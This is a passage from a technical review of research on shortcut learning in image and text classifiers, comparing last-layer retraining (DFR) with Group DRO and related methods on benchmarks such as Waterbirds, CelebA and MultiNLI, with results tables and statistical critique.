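Kirichenko and colleagues used ColorMNIST to examine more closely what happens as the shortcut becomes almost perfectly predictive. The ten digits form five classes (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), and each class has its own colour. A fixed share of the training images in each class have that colour, and the rest get one of the other four at random. Validation and test images have random colours. They trained a small convolutional network from scratch for five epochs and then refitted its last layer on the validation images.

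| Share of training digits in their class's colour | WGA before the refit | WGA after the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Colour unrelated to class | 94.5% | not needed |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

As the correlation rose from 80% to 95%, the original classifier lost 44 points while decoded accuracy lost about two. The last layer came to rely on the shortcut well before the embedding deteriorated much. Beyond 95% the embedding did too, and at 99.5% the refit fell 14 points short of the network trained without the correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a core feature can be decoded with high accuracy whenever the correlation is below 100%, or when the gap in difficulty between the core feature and the shortcut is smaller than it is for cars and trucks. The 99.5% result suggests that the quality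 of the core feature instead declines gradually as exceptions to the correlation become rarer.

The 77.3% at perfect correlation is hard to interpret, even though it is well above the 20% expected from guessing among five classes. Training did not require the network to use digit shape, so much of this accuracy may come from the general usefulness of convolutional filters, as it did for the digit-only network on Dominoes. Hermann and Lampinen found that even untrained networks carry a good deal of visual information. A linear classifier on the last convolutional layer of a network with random weights identified the shape of a large letter made up of small letters more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Refitting the last layer of an untrained network would show how much of the 77.3% came from training.

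### Networks that never trained on a minority example

The last experiment returns to the benchmarks, using the variant of the refit on training data that leaves the minority examples out of the first stage and restores them for the second. Its accuracy relative to the ordinary refit served earlier as evidence about memorization. It matters here because, between the two stages, the networks had never trained on an example where the shortcut was misleading.

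| Benchmark | WGA of the network trained without minority groups | After the refit | For comparison: ordinary network, held-out refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.9% | 89.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 21.7% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 73.0% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 8.4% | 66.5% | 70.1% |

Before the refit, two of these networks misclassified most of their worst group, and the CivilComments network misclassified nearly all of its own. Afterwards, their worst-group accuracy was within a few points of that of networks trained on the full data, and on CelebA it was slightly higher. Kirichenko and colleagues take this as strong support for their view that the representation is not at fault.

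Support for the claim that these networks have learned the core feature varies by benchmark, because removing the minority groups has different effects across benchmarks. On Waterbirds, it leaves only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so the background predicts the label perfectly and a network can fit the training set without using the bird's features. On CivilComments, it likewise leaves only toxic comments that mention an identity and harmless comments that don't, so the presence of an identity mention predicts the label perfectly.

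On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues removed only the blond men from the training data. Gender is then enough to classify the men, but roughly three quarters of the women aren't blond either, so the network still has to learn hair colour to classify some 94,000 portraits of women. The embedding should therefore encode hair colour, and the recovery to 89.0% WGA mainly shows that what the network learned from women carries over to men. On MultiNLI, removing the minority groups left the network's WGA unchanged at 65.9%, so that result is little evidence of how networks perform when no training examples contradict the shortcut.

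Leaving the minority examples out of the first stage also keeps the network from memorizing them, which is why this refit can beat the ordinary refit on training data. The majority examples in the reweighting set were still used in the first stage, and memorizing them would cause the same problem in reverse. In the worked example, if the third number, $z_3$, stored the labels of majority examples instead of minority ones, the refit would give the shortcut a weight of $-0.24$ instead of $0.24$, and accuracy would drop to 60% on the majority groups instead of the minority groups. Real networks recover so well that they seem to memorize majority examples much less than minority ones. They can fit the majority examples with little memorization because the shortcut already gives the right answer for them.

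### What remains of the simplicity-bias results

In their introduction, Kirichenko and colleagues call their finding contrary to those of Shah and colleagues and of Hermann and Lampinen. They later say that it does not contradict Shah and colleagues' finding and that it adds to Hermann and Lampinen's. This second description fits their data better.

The Dominoes experiment reproduces the central observation of Shah and colleagues that, with a perfect shortcut, a network's output depends on the simple feature alone. But the embedding can still contain the core feature. On MNIST-MNIST, a network with 0% worst-group accuracy had learned to tell 7 from 9 almost perfectly. On MNIST-CIFAR, however, the embedding held little more information about cars and trucks than that of a network trained only on digits. When as few as 1% of training examples broke the shortcut, the network learned the core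 feature there too.

Kirichenko and colleagues note that Shah and colleagues considered only perfect correlation, which is true of the stacked images but not of the artificial numerical data, where the simple feature was uninformative in 10% of the examples. The networks trained on the numerical data reached between 98% and nearly 100% accuracy on the training set, well above their accuracy on new data, so they had evidently memorized examples whose class the simple feature gave no information about.

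Exceptions do not always push a network towards the core feature. On Dominoes, 1% of exceptions was enough for cars and trucks, but on the numerical data even 10% of ambiguous examples was not. The complex features in that dataset split each class into several bands along a line, and the network had to find them in 50-dimensional data that had been randomly rotated. The gap in difficulty between the simple and complex features was probably much larger than in any photograph. A linear classifier might still have found traces of the complex features in the embeddings, but the networks' behaviour gives no reason to expect much.

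Hermann and Lampinen did look inside the network, which makes their results harder to set aside. When two features were equally predictive, trained networks favoured the one that was easier to decode from an untrained network, in the order colour, shape, texture. The Dominoes and ColorMNIST results do not contradict this. Decoded accuracy on ColorMNIST also fell as colour became a perfect predictor, as expected if the network needed shape less. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) continues this work with similar coloured and textured shapes, and its title states the finding.

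Kirichenko and colleagues reply that one can construct examples in which a network suppresses a predictive feature, but that in many practical problems it represents the core feature well. Hermann and Lampinen used only artificial data. Izmailov and colleagues call that study conceptually similar to their own, but say theirs differs in using large natural datasets. The reply from Kirichenko and colleagues is reasonable for Waterbirds and CelebA, but whether it holds for a new dataset depends on how hard that dataset's core feature is to learn, which can't be determined from results on those two benchmarks.

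The binary-string experiment of Hermann and Lampinen illustrates a case where last-layer retraining would fail. When the network had no use for the hard feature, which combined several input digits, decoders could still recover a single one of those digits from the last hidden layer about 80% of the time, but not the combination. The feature itself had not formed, so a new linear layer could not have used it.

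## How close the refit comes to full robust training

Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with methods that train every layer of the network against the shortcut. The main one is Group DRO, and another is ordinary training on a balanced subset of the training set.

| Method | Waterbirds WGA | Waterbirds mean | CelebA WGA | CelebA mean | MultiNLI WGA | MultiNLI mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
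| ERM | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| Full training on a balanced subset | 89.1% | not given | 85.6% | not given | 68.9% | not given |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% | 74.7% | 82.1% |

On Waterbirds, DFR raises worst-group accuracy 18.0 points above ERM, which is 109% of the 16.5 points gained by full robust training with Group DRO. On CelebA, DFR gains 41.4 points and Group DRO gains 42.0 (99%), and on MultiNLI they gain 8.8 and 11.8 (75%). On CivilComments the two methods are nearly level, with 70.1% for DFR and 69.9% for Group DRO.

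Sampling error in the test sets could explain two of the three differences. The 0.6-point difference on CelebA is about one portrait if blond men are the worst group. The smallest Waterbirds test groups have 642 images, so a score near 92% has a standard error of about one point, and DFR's lead of 1.5 points is weak evidence that it is better. The only clear shortfall is on MultiNLI, where three points is about 27 sentence pairs in a group of 886, or twice the standard error of either score. The paper's standard deviations over repeated runs don't include sampling error in the test set, because every run uses the same test examples.

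Group DRO also loses some mean accuracy, with a drop of 4.6 points on Waterbirds (compared with 3.9 for DFR), 2.4 on CelebA (4.0 for DFR) and 1.4 on MultiNLI (0.7 for DFR). DFR is ahead of Group DRO on both worst-group and mean accuracy on Waterbirds, and slightly behind on both on CelebA. Elsewhere the same paper gives DFR's mean accuracy on CelebA as 89.6%, which would make its loss there 5.7 points.

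On MultiNLI, DFR has higher mean accuracy than Group DRO but lower WGA, which suggests that part of the shortfall may come from how the refit weights the groups rather than from anything missing in the embeddings. DFR gives every group the same weight, while Group DRO keeps moving weight to whichever group has the highest loss. If one group is harder than the rest, equal weights will leave it with lower accuracy, so they may not be the best choice for MultiNLI.

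### Group labels and extra data

DFR needs far fewer group labels than Group DRO, which trains on group labels from the training set and uses those from the validation set to choose its settings. On CelebA, DFR needs 19,867 group labels, compared with 182,637 for Group DRO. DFR needs a fifth as many as Group DRO on Waterbirds and a little over a quarter as many on MultiNLI.

However, unlike Group DRO, DFR fits parameters to the validation examples. This helps DFR on Waterbirds, where the smallest group is more than twice as large in the validation set as in the training set. On CelebA and MultiNLI, the smallest group is larger in the training set, which favors Group DRO. CelebA, for example, has 182 blond men in its validation set and 1,387 in its training set.

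Refitting on the training data removes this difference, since the method then uses the same data and labels as Group DRO. The table below gives the share of the gap between ERM and Group DRO that each approach closes. It includes Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), a method by Nam and colleagues that starts from the same validation labels as DFR, uses semi-supervised learning to infer labels for the training set, and trains the whole network with them.

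| Method | Group labels used for fitting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | validation | 109% | 99% | 75% |
| SSA | validation | 85% | 102% | 91% |
| Refit on training data, minority examples kept out of the first stage | training | 91% | 100% | 60% |
| Refit on training data | training | 93% | 80% | 47% |
| Full training on a balanced subset | training | 86% | 92% | 25% |

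DFR loses its lead on Waterbirds when the refit uses the training data, scoring 90.2% against 91.4% for Group DRO. The gap is still very small for a method that changes only one layer. On CelebA, the refit matches Group DRO with the same data only if the first stage of training leaves out the blond men. This fits the earlier evidence that a refit works less well on examples the network has already seen, because the network has memorized them.

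Every variant is still weakest on MultiNLI. SSA uses the same labels as DFR and reaches a WGA of 76.6% there, nearly two points higher, so a lack of group labels can't fully explain why DFR falls short. Training the whole network either improves the features or finds a better weighting of them than the refit does.

### Other uses of the same balanced data

For Waterbirds and CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the balanced validation images for ten epochs, without using the training sets. WGA was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, well above ERM but about four points below DFR on each.

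These scores are close to those for full training on a balanced subset of the training set (89.1% and 85.6%), even though the amounts of data differ greatly. The balanced validation data contain 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA, while the balanced training subsets contain 224 and 5,548. DFR, which beats both kinds of full training, also uses a feature extractor trained on the complete, biased training set. The extra majority examples seem to help the network learn something useful about birds and hair, even though they also lead it to learn the shortcut.

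The evidence for this is stronger on MultiNLI. Its balanced training subset has 9,126 pairs, or 4.4% of the training set. Training all of BERT on only this subset gives 68.9% WGA, while training BERT on the full training set and then refitting the last layer on a balanced subset of the same size gives 71.5%. On CelebA, training on the balanced subset does better (85.6% against 80.7% for the refit), but there the model's memorization of the blond men lowers the refit's accuracy.

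Resetting more layers and retraining them on balanced validation data didn't beat DFR either. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning the pretrained network scored 54 points higher than retraining every layer from scratch, so the result depends heavily on ImageNet weights.

None of these runs fine-tunes all layers of the ERM network on the balanced data, which would be the most direct check on whether the ERM feature extractor has room to improve. The fine-tuned network was never trained on the main training set, and the retrained layers lost what they had learned, so both started at a disadvantage compared with DFR.

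### Texture, where the refit falls far short

The refit fared much worse in a comparison on ImageNet. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture, while people mostly go by shape. Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized ImageNet, a copy of the dataset in which style transfer removes the original textures, so a network has to rely on shape. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 on these images and compared it with networks whose layers were all trained on them.

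The measure is shape bias, the share of decisions that follow shape on test images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of images with blur, noise and other corruptions.

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Whole network, stylized images | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
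| Last layer only, stylized images | 34.0% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
| Whole network, both kinds of image | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |
| Last layer only, both kinds of image | 30.6% | 74.5% | 40.7% |

With stylized images alone, the refit raises shape bias by 12.6 points, which is 21% of the 60 points that full training adds. With both kinds of image, it achieves 69% of full training's gain in shape bias but only 15% of its gain in accuracy on corrupted images. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that retraining the whole network still gives the highest shape bias.

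Shape bias measures only which cue determines the output, so a network with a low shape bias may still have learned shape features. A ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones had a shape bias of 20.5%, yet it transferred better to another task, which suggests that it had learned better shape features. The results on corrupted images are stronger evidence that refitting has limits. The refit used the same images as full training but gained less than one point of accuracy, while full training gained six. The Waterbirds and CelebA results therefore don't establish that a refit can replace full training for every kind of shortcut.

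### Refitting networks that trained against the shortcut

A refitted ERM network can match Group DRO even if Group DRO learned better features, because Group DRO's own last layer might not make full use of them. Izmailov and colleagues checked for this by applying the same refit to networks trained with different methods.

Besides ERM and Group DRO, they tried group reweighting, which samples each group equally often throughout training. For Group DRO, they searched over settings, with more than twenty combinations on Waterbirds, and picked the run and stopping point with the best validation WGA. They didn't tune the ERM or reweighting runs for WGA. Each cell below gives WGA before and after the refit.

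| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9% → 91.1% | 44.0% → 89.4% | 67.5% → 72.6% | 61.0% → 78.8% |
| Group reweighting | 67.7% → 91.3% | 49.1% → 85.4% | 62.0% → 71.6% | 73.5% → 79.3% |
| Group reweighting, stopped early | 77.4% → 90.7% | 83.7% → 89.8% | not run | 74.7% → 77.0% |
| Group DRO, last checkpoint | 68.5% → 88.2% | 66.3% → 90.4% | 70.1% → 71.8% | 70.6% → 80.2% |
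| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.7% → 89.9% | 90.6% → 91.1% | 73.5% → 73.3% | 80.4% → 77.3% |

Before the refit, early-stopped Group DRO beats ERM by 22 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA. Afterward, ERM is about a point ahead on Waterbirds and under two points behind on CelebA. The refit adds at most half a point to the early-stopped Group DRO networks in the table, so their last layers were already close to the best the refit could find.

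A satellite-image benchmark grouped by world region shows the same pattern. The refit raised ERM from 31.4% to 41.6% and early-stopped Group DRO from 33.1% to 42.5%. Both gains come partly from image dates, since the validation and test images are more recent than the training images.

Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Group DRO works by improving the last layer rather than the representation. In the two-feature example, a training method that made the core reading less noisy would raise accuracy after a balanced refit. A method that only moved weight from the shortcut to the core reading would leave accuracy after the refit unchanged, however much it improved the original classifier. The measured networks behave as if training had only moved the weight.

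Their experiments on weight decay fit this reading. Weight decay penalizes large parameters, and Sagawa and colleagues had to strengthen it to make Group DRO work. On CelebA, before the refit, ERM without weight decay had the lowest WGA of all the strengths they tried, about five points below the best, but it had the highest after the refit. The penalty seems to have reduced the last layer's reliance on gender without improving the embedding's information about hair.

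### How far the inference holds

Izmailov and colleagues state that no robust training method improved on ERM by more than one or two points after the refit, and the table supports this. Some methods fell below ERM by a wider margin. Group reweighting without early stopping finished four points below it on CelebA, and the last Group DRO checkpoint finished nearly three points below it on Waterbirds. Training against the shortcut for too long can make the features slightly worse.

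CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, too few to detect small improvements. A score near 89% on that group has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the 1.7-point advantage of Group DRO's features could be chance, or the true advantage could be four points. Even a small difference would matter at this accuracy, since going from 89.4% to 91.1% would remove about a sixth of the remaining errors. The results rule out a difference in features on the order of the 47-point gap before the refit, but not a modest one.

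Izmailov and colleagues could also have missed a Group DRO run with better embeddings but a worse last layer, because they selected the run whose own last layer did best. This happened on CivilComments, where the last checkpoint reached 80.2% after the refit and the early-stopped one reached only 77.3%. Even so, 80.2% is just 1.4 points higher than the refitted ERM network's result.

The CivilComments results also show a weakness in the measurement. The early-stopped Group DRO network had 80.4% WGA with its own last layer and lost three points when the refit replaced it. Both layers are linear and use the same embeddings, so the refit can't have found the best linear layer. Decoded accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy the embeddings allow, and the bound can be at least three points too low. Two networks with the same decoded accuracy might differ by that much in the accuracy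 of the best linear classifier on their embeddings. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that DFR isn't guaranteed to find the optimal linear classifier.

The claim about the last layer also goes slightly further than the measurements support. A feature extractor can reduce the influence of the background by shrinking the numbers that encode it, without changing the last layer. DFR standardizes every number in the embedding before fitting, which undoes the shrinking. After the refit, a network that reweighted its features in the extractor would therefore look the same as one that did so in the last layer. The refit shows that Group DRO's embeddings contain about as much usable information as ERM's, but it can't show which part of the network Group DRO changed.

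With these qualifications, the conclusion is sound for the two image benchmarks, where the shift in WGA before the refit was far larger than any of the errors above. It is less certain for MultiNLI, where the best Group DRO run reached only 73.5%, against 77.7% for Group DRO in the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues. Refitting the last layer of a 77.7% network would better test the finding that Group DRO has no better features than ERM on MultiNLI.

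### Newer methods and shifting baselines

Robust training has moved on since 2022. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, train the whole network with group labels and add a term to the worst-group loss. During training, they compute the mean embedding of each group. The difference between two groups with the same label but different backgrounds gives a spurious direction $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, and the difference between two groups with the same background but different labels gives a core direction $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. In their simplified model, the worst group's error rate is typically

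$$E = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac12\,\mathrm{cor}(\beta,\Delta_{\text{spur}})\,\|\Delta_{\text{spur}}\| \;-\; \tfrac12\,\mathrm{cor}(\beta,\Delta_{\text{core}})\,\|\Delta_{\text{core}}\|\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\beta$ is the last layer's weights, $\mathrm{cor}$ measures how closely those weights follow a direction, and the lengths take account of the spread of the embeddings. The formula separates what a refit can fix from what it can't. A new last layer changes the two $\mathrm{cor}$ terms. Only a new feature extractor can move the groups' means further apart or closer together. The added loss term pushes on both.

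This method, SCER, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA and 76.8% on MultiNLI. These scores are 1.7 points lower than DFR's original result on Waterbirds, 3.1 points higher on CelebA and 2.1 points higher on MultiNLI. But Park and colleagues don't include DFR in their main comparison, and their baselines, taken from a 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, are very different from the earlier ones.

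| Benchmark | Source of the figures | ERM | Group DRO | ERM after refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| | Izmailov and colleagues | 68.9% | 90.7% | 91.1% |
| | Park and colleagues | 69.1% | 78.6% | not given |
| CelebA | Kirichenko and colleagues | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| | Izmailov and colleagues | 44.0% | 90.6% | 89.4% |
| | Park and colleagues | 62.6% | 89.0% | not given |
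| MultiNLI | Kirichenko and colleagues | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| | Izmailov and colleagues | 67.5% | 73.5% | 72.6% |
| | Park and colleagues | 66.8% | 76.0% | not given |

ERM's WGA varies so much because the ERM objective hardly depends on it. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training set. Raising their accuracy from 46.9% to 62.6% changes mean accuracy by about 0.13 points, so two networks can do almost equally well on the ERM objective and differ by 16 points in WGA. Incidental training choices then determine WGA. For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues used a constant learning rate, while Izmailov and colleagues used a larger one that declined during training and a weaker penalty on the parameters. For CelebA, they trained for 50 and 20 epochs, respectively.

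Kirichenko and colleagues cite a finding by Idrissi and colleagues that ERM is a strong baseline when its settings are tuned for validation WGA. Group DRO also depends on tuning, since its scores differ with and without early stopping.

Even mean accuracy isn't always computed the same way. The ERM baseline's mean accuracy on Waterbirds is 84.1% in the comparison by Park and colleagues and 98.1% in the 2022 comparison, probably because the lower figure is an unweighted average over the test set. On CelebA, whose test set has nearly the same mix of groups as its training set, the two figures are 95.1% and 95.3%.

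The share of the gap that DFR closes varies between papers because it depends on both the ERM and Group DRO scores. With the figures from Izmailov and colleagues, the refit closes 102% of the gap on Waterbirds, 97% on CelebA and 85% on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI shortfall looks much smaller with these figures only because their Group DRO was weaker. WGA after the refit is steadier than the share of the gap closed, since it differs by at most 2.1 points between the two papers, while ERM scores differ by up to six.

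*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines new training with a refit and needs no group labels for the training set. It sorts the training examples by how much closer each embedding is to its own class mean than to the other class's mean, splits them at the median, and penalizes differences in loss between the two halves. It then refits the last layer of several saved versions of the network on balanced validation data and keeps the version with the best validation WGA after the refit.

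This method reached 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, which is 0.2 and 1.0 points above the original DFR. Those margins are too small to show that the new training improved the features, and a controlled experiment in the same paper suggests that it mostly didn't. Two versions of the training differed in WGA by about ten points before the refit (78.9% and 69.0%) but were almost equal after it (90.3% and 90.6%). Izmailov and colleagues found the same pattern four years earlier with a different training method.

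Wang and colleagues take the baseline scores in their main comparison from the original papers, so the methods were not all run under the same conditions. On the published figures, the 2022 ranking holds for Waterbirds, where the refit is level with full training or slightly ahead, and for MultiNLI, where full training is two or three points ahead. On CelebA, full training now scores higher, at 90.6% and 91.4% against 88.3% and 89.4% for refitted ERM networks. If blond men are the worst group, that is a difference of two to six portraits.

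*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), an independent rerun under harsher conditions, gives a less favourable picture of both DFR and Group DRO. It tested correction methods on small image datasets with a very strong shortcut, which was also present in the validation set. Group DRO was applied to an already biased network rather than used from the start, so that every method began from the same point. Methods that first use an explanation technique to find what the network relies on generally did better than DFR and Group DRO. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered images to the training set to expose flaws in the network's reasoning, was the most consistent.

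Delzer and Bender also found that tuning the methods became unreliable with so few minority examples in the validation set. This affects DFR in two ways, because it uses the validation set both to choose its penalty and to fit its weights. The Waterbirds validation set is free of the shortcut and has 133 waterbirds on land among its 1,199 photographs. A practitioner whose validation data had the same bias as the training data would need about 11,400 photographs to get that many.

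## Whether the features came from biased training, pretraining or the refit

A successful refit shows that a linear layer can read the core feature from the embedding, but not how the feature got there. The network may have learned it while training on the biased data, or during pretraining, an earlier round of training on a much larger and unrelated dataset. Or the new last layer may have assembled it from general-purpose features, using the labelled examples in the reweighting set. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants a working classifier, but Kirichenko and colleagues' claim that ordinary training learns core features depends on it.

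### ResNet-50 with and without ImageNet

Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of three versions of a ResNet-50 on balanced validation data to separate the effect of pretraining from that of training on the benchmark. The table gives the worst-group accuracy (WGA) for each version.

| Training before the refit | Waterbirds, original layer | Waterbirds, refitted | CelebA, original layer | CelebA, refitted |
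|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the benchmark | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Benchmark only, from random weights | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | none | 88.7% | none | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, the refit adds 18.0 points to the usual network. ImageNet features and about 500 balanced images account for 13.8 of those points, without the Waterbirds training set. Training on that set adds the other 4.2 points, or about 27 images in a test group of 642. Izmailov and colleagues found a similar gap, with 88.2% for the ResNet-50 not trained on Waterbirds and 91.1% for their network after training on it.

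Without ImageNet pretraining, the refitted Waterbirds network scores 53.9%, close to chance. This is weak evidence that the shortcut kept the network from learning bird features, because the network performed poorly overall. Its mean accuracy before the refit was 88.0%, below the 95% that predicting from the background alone would give. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the small training set of about 4,800 images. Training from random weights on a version without the shortcut would show whether the shortcut itself did any damage, but their comparison doesn't include such a run.

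The pattern is reversed on CelebA, which has 162,770 training images. The network trained only on CelebA reaches 85.0% worst-group accuracy after the refit, 12 points more than the ImageNet features. Adding ImageNet pretraining raises this by 3.3 points, or about six portraits if blond men are the worst group. Biased training alone therefore put most of the usable information about hair colour into the embedding.

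The Waterbirds network trained without any minority examples reached 89.9% after a refit, only 1.2 points above the ImageNet features alone. Its refit used fewer images (224, against 532), which put it at a slight disadvantage, but its bird features could still have come almost entirely from ImageNet. The equivalent CelebA network reached 89.0%, 16 points above the ImageNet features, so it must have learned a good deal about hair from portraits that included no blond men.

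### Waterbirds as a test of feature learning

Results with larger networks show more clearly that pretraining can supply the features needed for Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues took a large ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, that had been trained only on ImageNet-22k, an extended version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories. After they refitted its last layer, it reached 94% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. When they also trained the network on Waterbirds before the refit, it reached 94.3%, a difference of about two images in the smallest test groups. ImageNet-22k includes many of the Waterbirds bird types among its categories, so the network had already learned to recognize them.

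For most of the networks they tried, training on Waterbirds improved worst-group accuracy after the refit very little, if at all. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of feature learning, especially after large-scale pretraining. A benchmark can measure how well a training method learns features only if the network lacks those features when training starts.

The warning also applies to comparisons between robust training methods, which mostly start from the same pretrained ResNet-50. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast, which first infer which training examples belong to minority groups, score 86.7% and 88.5% on Waterbirds. Group DRO scores 91.4%. A linear layer on unmodified ImageNet features scores 88.7%, though it is fit on group-labelled images, unlike Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast. Three years later,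 Park and colleagues still started from a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and a pretrained BERT for text.

CelebA is better evidence because training on it makes a clear difference. Izmailov and colleagues found that it raised WGA after the refit for every network they tried. The ResNet-50 gains 15 points in the table above. Fine-tuning the pretrained ResNet-50 on only the balanced validation images also beat refitting its last layer on them, by 11 points on CelebA but just 0.6 points on Waterbirds. ImageNet pretraining evidently prepares a network much better for classifying birds than for classifying hair color.

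The advantage of training on CelebA shrinks as pretraining grows. The largest ConvNeXt, pretrained on ImageNet-22k, reached 88.3% worst-group accuracy without training on CelebA, the same as the fully trained ResNet-50. The best network that did train on CelebA reached 92.2%. If blond men are the worst group, that gap is seven portraits out of 180.

Izmailov and colleagues also refit the last layer to predict the shortcut instead of the label. During training on CelebA, gender became harder to decode from the embeddings of many of the networks, even though their own last layers relied on it. On Waterbirds, there was no consistent change in how well the refit predicted the background. Neither result fits the idea that biased training steadily replaces core features with shortcuts.

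### Where MultiNLI features come from

For the text benchmark, Izmailov and colleagues refitted four pretrained language models before and after training them on MultiNLI. One of the four, DeBERTa, is a later model of the same type as BERT.

| Network | WGA after a refit, before training on MultiNLI | WGA after a refit, after training on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 37.4% | 73.8% |
| BERT-Large | 34.4% | 76.6% |
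| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 84.8% |

Guessing among three labels would give 33%, so a linear layer can extract almost no information about entailment from the pretrained BERT models. Training on MultiNLI adds 36 points for BERT-Base, and that gain did not come from features that a linear layer could already use after pretraining.

Pretraining still matters. A BERT-Base trained on MultiNLI from random weights reached only 45.4% after the refit, although the refit recovered the presence of a negation word from the same embeddings with 94.9% WGA. The embeddings encoded the shortcut in an easily decodable form but contained very little of the core feature, as Hermann and Lampinen described in small networks. Pretraining seems to supply information that becomes linearly decodable only after the network trains on the task.

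Training can also destroy information. With a very strong penalty on large parameters (a weight decay of 30), BERT-Base scored 28.9% after the refit, lower than the same network scored before training on MultiNLI.

Biased training clearly built the core feature on CelebA and MultiNLI, but these are the two benchmarks where the shortcut is least useful. Gender can't separate blond women from other women, and only 7% of the MultiNLI pairs contain a negation word. Waterbirds has a strong shortcut, but pretraining supplies most of its core feature. None of the three benchmarks shows a network learning a feature from scratch despite a strong shortcut present in every example. The best evidence for that comes from small networks with no pretraining on Dominoes and ColorMNIST, whose core features remained decodable when the shortcut predicted the label correctly 95% of the time.

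### Ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy after the refit

Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, varying the architecture and the pretraining, and refitted the last layer of each. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) after the refit increased roughly linearly with the network's mean accuracy before it. WGA before the refit did not follow mean accuracy in this way. On Waterbirds, many networks had a WGA of about 20% regardless of their mean accuracy. On CelebA, the network with the highest WGA before the refit (51%) was a ResNet-101 with a lower mean accuracy than the largest ConvNeXt.

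The best results were 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, both from a large ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet-22k and then on ordinary ImageNet. The Waterbirds result is six points above that of the refitted ResNet-50 in the same paper, with about two thirds fewer errors. Most of the ResNet-50's errors after the refit must have come from its embeddings, since a different feature extractor avoided them with the same refitting procedure. Whether a network has learned the core feature is therefore a matter of degree. Replacing ERM with Group DRO made less difference, changing the result by a point or two.

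The straight line supports the claim in one respect. Minority groups make up only 5% of the mean on Waterbirds and 1% on CelebA, so the networks could have raised their mean accuracy by detecting the shortcut better, which would not have helped the refit. They seem to have improved mainly by detecting the core feature better. This is less surprising because the background alone gives 95% accuracy on Waterbirds and gender alone gives 85% on CelebA, so any accuracy on new images above those levels has to come from the bird or the hair.

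But the line doesn't show that biased training produced the core features, because both quantities depend on pretraining. Training on Waterbirds adds little to most networks, so the differences between the 78 networks must largely have existed beforehand.

Izmailov and colleagues included two datasets whose images look nothing like ImageNet, so that a network could not rely on transfer. Neither tests the claim in the form it takes on Waterbirds. In the satellite images, the groups are world regions, and the aim is to do well in rare regions rather than to ignore a shortcut. In the chest X-rays, the task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut is the chest drain used to treat it. There are no known X-rays of healthy patients with a drain, so nobody can build a balanced reweighting set. Izmailov and colleagues instead fitted the new layer to all the validation data. The worst-group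 score, measured as the probability of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one, rose only from 68.8% to 71.6%, and the straight-line relationship disappeared.

### How a linear layer can succeed on borrowed features

Researchers who study language models have long trained small classifiers, called probes, on a network's internal vectors to see what information the vectors hold. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the practice and its known weaknesses. A last layer refit on balanced data is a linear probe, and it shares the main weakness. It learns from labelled examples, so part of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from what the network had already learned.

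The digit-only Dominoes network of Kirichenko and colleagues shows how large that part can be. After a refit, it scored 92.1% on coats and dresses, although its original training had never required it to recognise a coat. Its filters presumably respond to strokes, edges and outlines. Coats and dresses differ in outline, so the refit only had to find which combination of responses separates them. Filters learned from white-on-black digits help much less with colour photographs of vehicles, on which the refitted network scored 61.4%.

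A small calculation shows why this works even if no single feature is any good. Suppose an embedding has 400 numbers and each one is

$$z_j = \mu y + \varepsilon_j$$

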